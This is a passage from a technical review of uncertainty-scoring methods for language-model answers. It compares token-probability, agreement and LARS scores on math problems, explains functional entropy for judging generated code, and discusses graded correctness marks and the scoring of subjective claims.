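| Sequence probability | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| LNS | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Agreement | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
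| p(True) | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Best ensemble | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

As on SimpleQA, both measures of token probability worked poorly for Gemini-2.5-Pro, which reasons before it answers, and agreement worked well. For GPT-4o, which has no separate reasoning stage, token probabilities worked about as well as the best ensemble. Reasoning may not be the cause of this difference, because the Gemini models also solved about nine in ten of the problems and the GPT models about a quarter. The study scored the models' answers but not their reasoning.

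The text of a model's reasoning can still contain useful evidence. Fedorova and colleagues improved the calibration of Qwen3-8B by checking whether its reasoning had considered several plausible answers. Shi and colleagues' LProp scorer updates its estimate of the risk of error as the model reasons. LARS is less suited to this because long reasoning doesn't fit into its 512-token input.

Checking the result may be more effective than measuring uncertainty about its text, since another capable model can redo the arithmetic and detect a wrong total. On GSM8K with GPT-4o-mini, Yaldiz and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.840 for LARS and 0.933 for a method in which several language models judge an answer together. With Llama-3-8B, though, the collaborative method reached only 0.689, compared with 0.834 for LARS, so collaboration isn't reliably better.

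A final answer can be correct even when some of the steps are wrong, because two mistakes can cancel out or the model can write a wrong line and then correct it. A scorer trained on final answers learns to predict whether the answer is correct, so it may be a poor guide to whether each step is valid. This matters if a student will learn from the steps.

### Comparing what programs do

Code is easier to check than a biography, because a team can often run it on test cases. An uncertainty score is useful when they can't, for instance because the program needs a private database or nobody has written tests. But the usual ways of comparing sampled answers fail on code. Two programs that add up a list can look different, one using a loop and the other a built-in function, and still always give the same result. Programs that differ only in whether they use "<" or "<=" can behave differently.

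Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, replace the comparison of meanings in semantic entropy with a comparison of behaviour:

1. The model writes one program greedily and ten more by sampling.
2. Gemini-2.5-Flash reads pairs of programs and judges whether they would give the same output for every valid input.
3. Programs that it judges equivalent form a group.
4. The method computes the entropy of the groups from the share of programs P in each:

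functional entropy = −(P₁ log P₁ + P₂ log P₂ + … + Pₖ log Pₖ)

Dividing the entropy by log 11, its highest possible value for eleven programs, and subtracting the result from 1 gives a confidence between 0 and 1. If the eleven programs form groups of eight, two and one, the entropy is 0.76 and the confidence is 0.68, whether the original program belongs to the group of eight or stands alone. A related measure, the functional equivalence rate, is the share of the ten samples that behave like the original. It would be 0.7 in the first case and 0 in the second.

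Bouchard and colleagues tested five Gemini and GPT models on 1,055 Python problems, 386 Java problems and 270 SQL database queries. The table shows AUROC averaged over the five models. Minimum token negentropy scores a program by the position where the probabilities of the most likely tokens are most evenly spread. CodeBLEU measures how similar the samples are in wording and structure.

| Measure | Extra programs | Python | Java | SQL |
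| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LNS | none | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Minimum token probability | none | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Minimum token negentropy | none | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| CodeBLEU similarity | ten | 0.78 | 0.67 | not supported |
| Functional entropy | ten | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

Functional entropy beat the strongest of these token-probability measures by about 0.08 on Python and SQL, but by only 0.02 on Java. It or one of its two close relatives scored best in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and language. Ordinary semantic entropy was close to chance in nearly every case, because the model that compares meanings put almost all programs into one group.

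On Java, comparing behaviour did no better than comparing structure. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that Java's fixed boilerplate makes the samples too much alike. Some of the Java problems may also have unclear descriptions or faulty tests, in which case a model that consistently writes a sensible program would be confident and still fail. Gemini-2.5-Pro solved only 53 per cent of the Java problems, though they are translations of basic exercises, compared with 91 per cent of the Python problems, which come from programming competitions and interview practice.

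Functional entropy doesn't run the programs, so it depends on how well its judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash, predicts what they do. No procedure can decide whether every pair of programs is equivalent. Bouchard and colleagues checked the groups by running the code, which confirmed 93 to 97 per cent of the judgements that programs were equivalent. The judge more often separated programs that behaved alike, which affected 10 to 18 per cent of the Python responses and perhaps as many as 45 per cent of the SQL ones. These mistakes make the model that wrote the programs look less certain than it is, which is usually safer than making it look more certain. Replacing Gemini-2.5-Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the judge lowered AUROC by up to 0.07.

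Five samples gave nearly the same AUROC as ten and need at most 15 comparisons. But like other measures of agreement, functional entropy will miss a mistake that all the samples share, such as failing to handle an empty list. Bouchard and colleagues recommend running the code instead when good tests exist.

### When an answer is partly right

In the Python and Java tests, a program counts as correct only if it passes every test case. A program that fails one test out of twenty gets the same mark as one that doesn't start. This scoring is reasonable for software that will run unattended, but a programmer who plans to edit the code might prefer the program with one bug.

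Graded marks, such as the AlignScore values that Stacey and colleagues used to train most of their probes, keep that difference. A scorer such as LARS could also learn from graded marks, because its cross-entropy loss works when the mark g is a fraction and is lowest when the score q equals g. For example, if three of five experts accept an answer, g could be 0.6.

With right-or-wrong marks, a q of 0.6 means the answer has a 60 per cent chance of being right, but with graded marks it could also mean that the answer is certainly 60 per cent right, or that experts disagree about it. Checking the facts can settle the first case, and the answer needs editing in the second, but checking won't remove the disagreement in the third.

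A long text can be graded by the share of its claims that are true, but this rewards a model for writing little, since a one-sentence biography scores 100 per cent if the sentence is true. A high score can also hide a serious mistake among easy claims. A text about a medicine that makes 19 true claims and gives the wrong dose scores 95 per cent. A clinic would need to weight claims by the harm they could do and check separately for missing information.

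Some claims are subjective and can't be marked right or wrong. Bakman and colleagues split a text about the games company Blizzard Entertainment into claims, one of which is that the company is renowned for its storytelling. They list this as a factual claim, alongside the company's founding year. Chauhan and colleagues instead have a language model sort claims into objective and subjective, and drop the subjective ones before marking. This makes the marks more reliable, but the results then apply only to the factual part of the text, so an essay with correct dates and bad arguments would still get excellent marks.

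Open-ended tasks are also a problem for measures of agreement, because different answers can all be good. If a programming problem asks for any route through a maze, two correct programs may return different routes. Functional entropy would put them in separate groups and indicate uncertainty, although both would pass a test that accepts every valid route.
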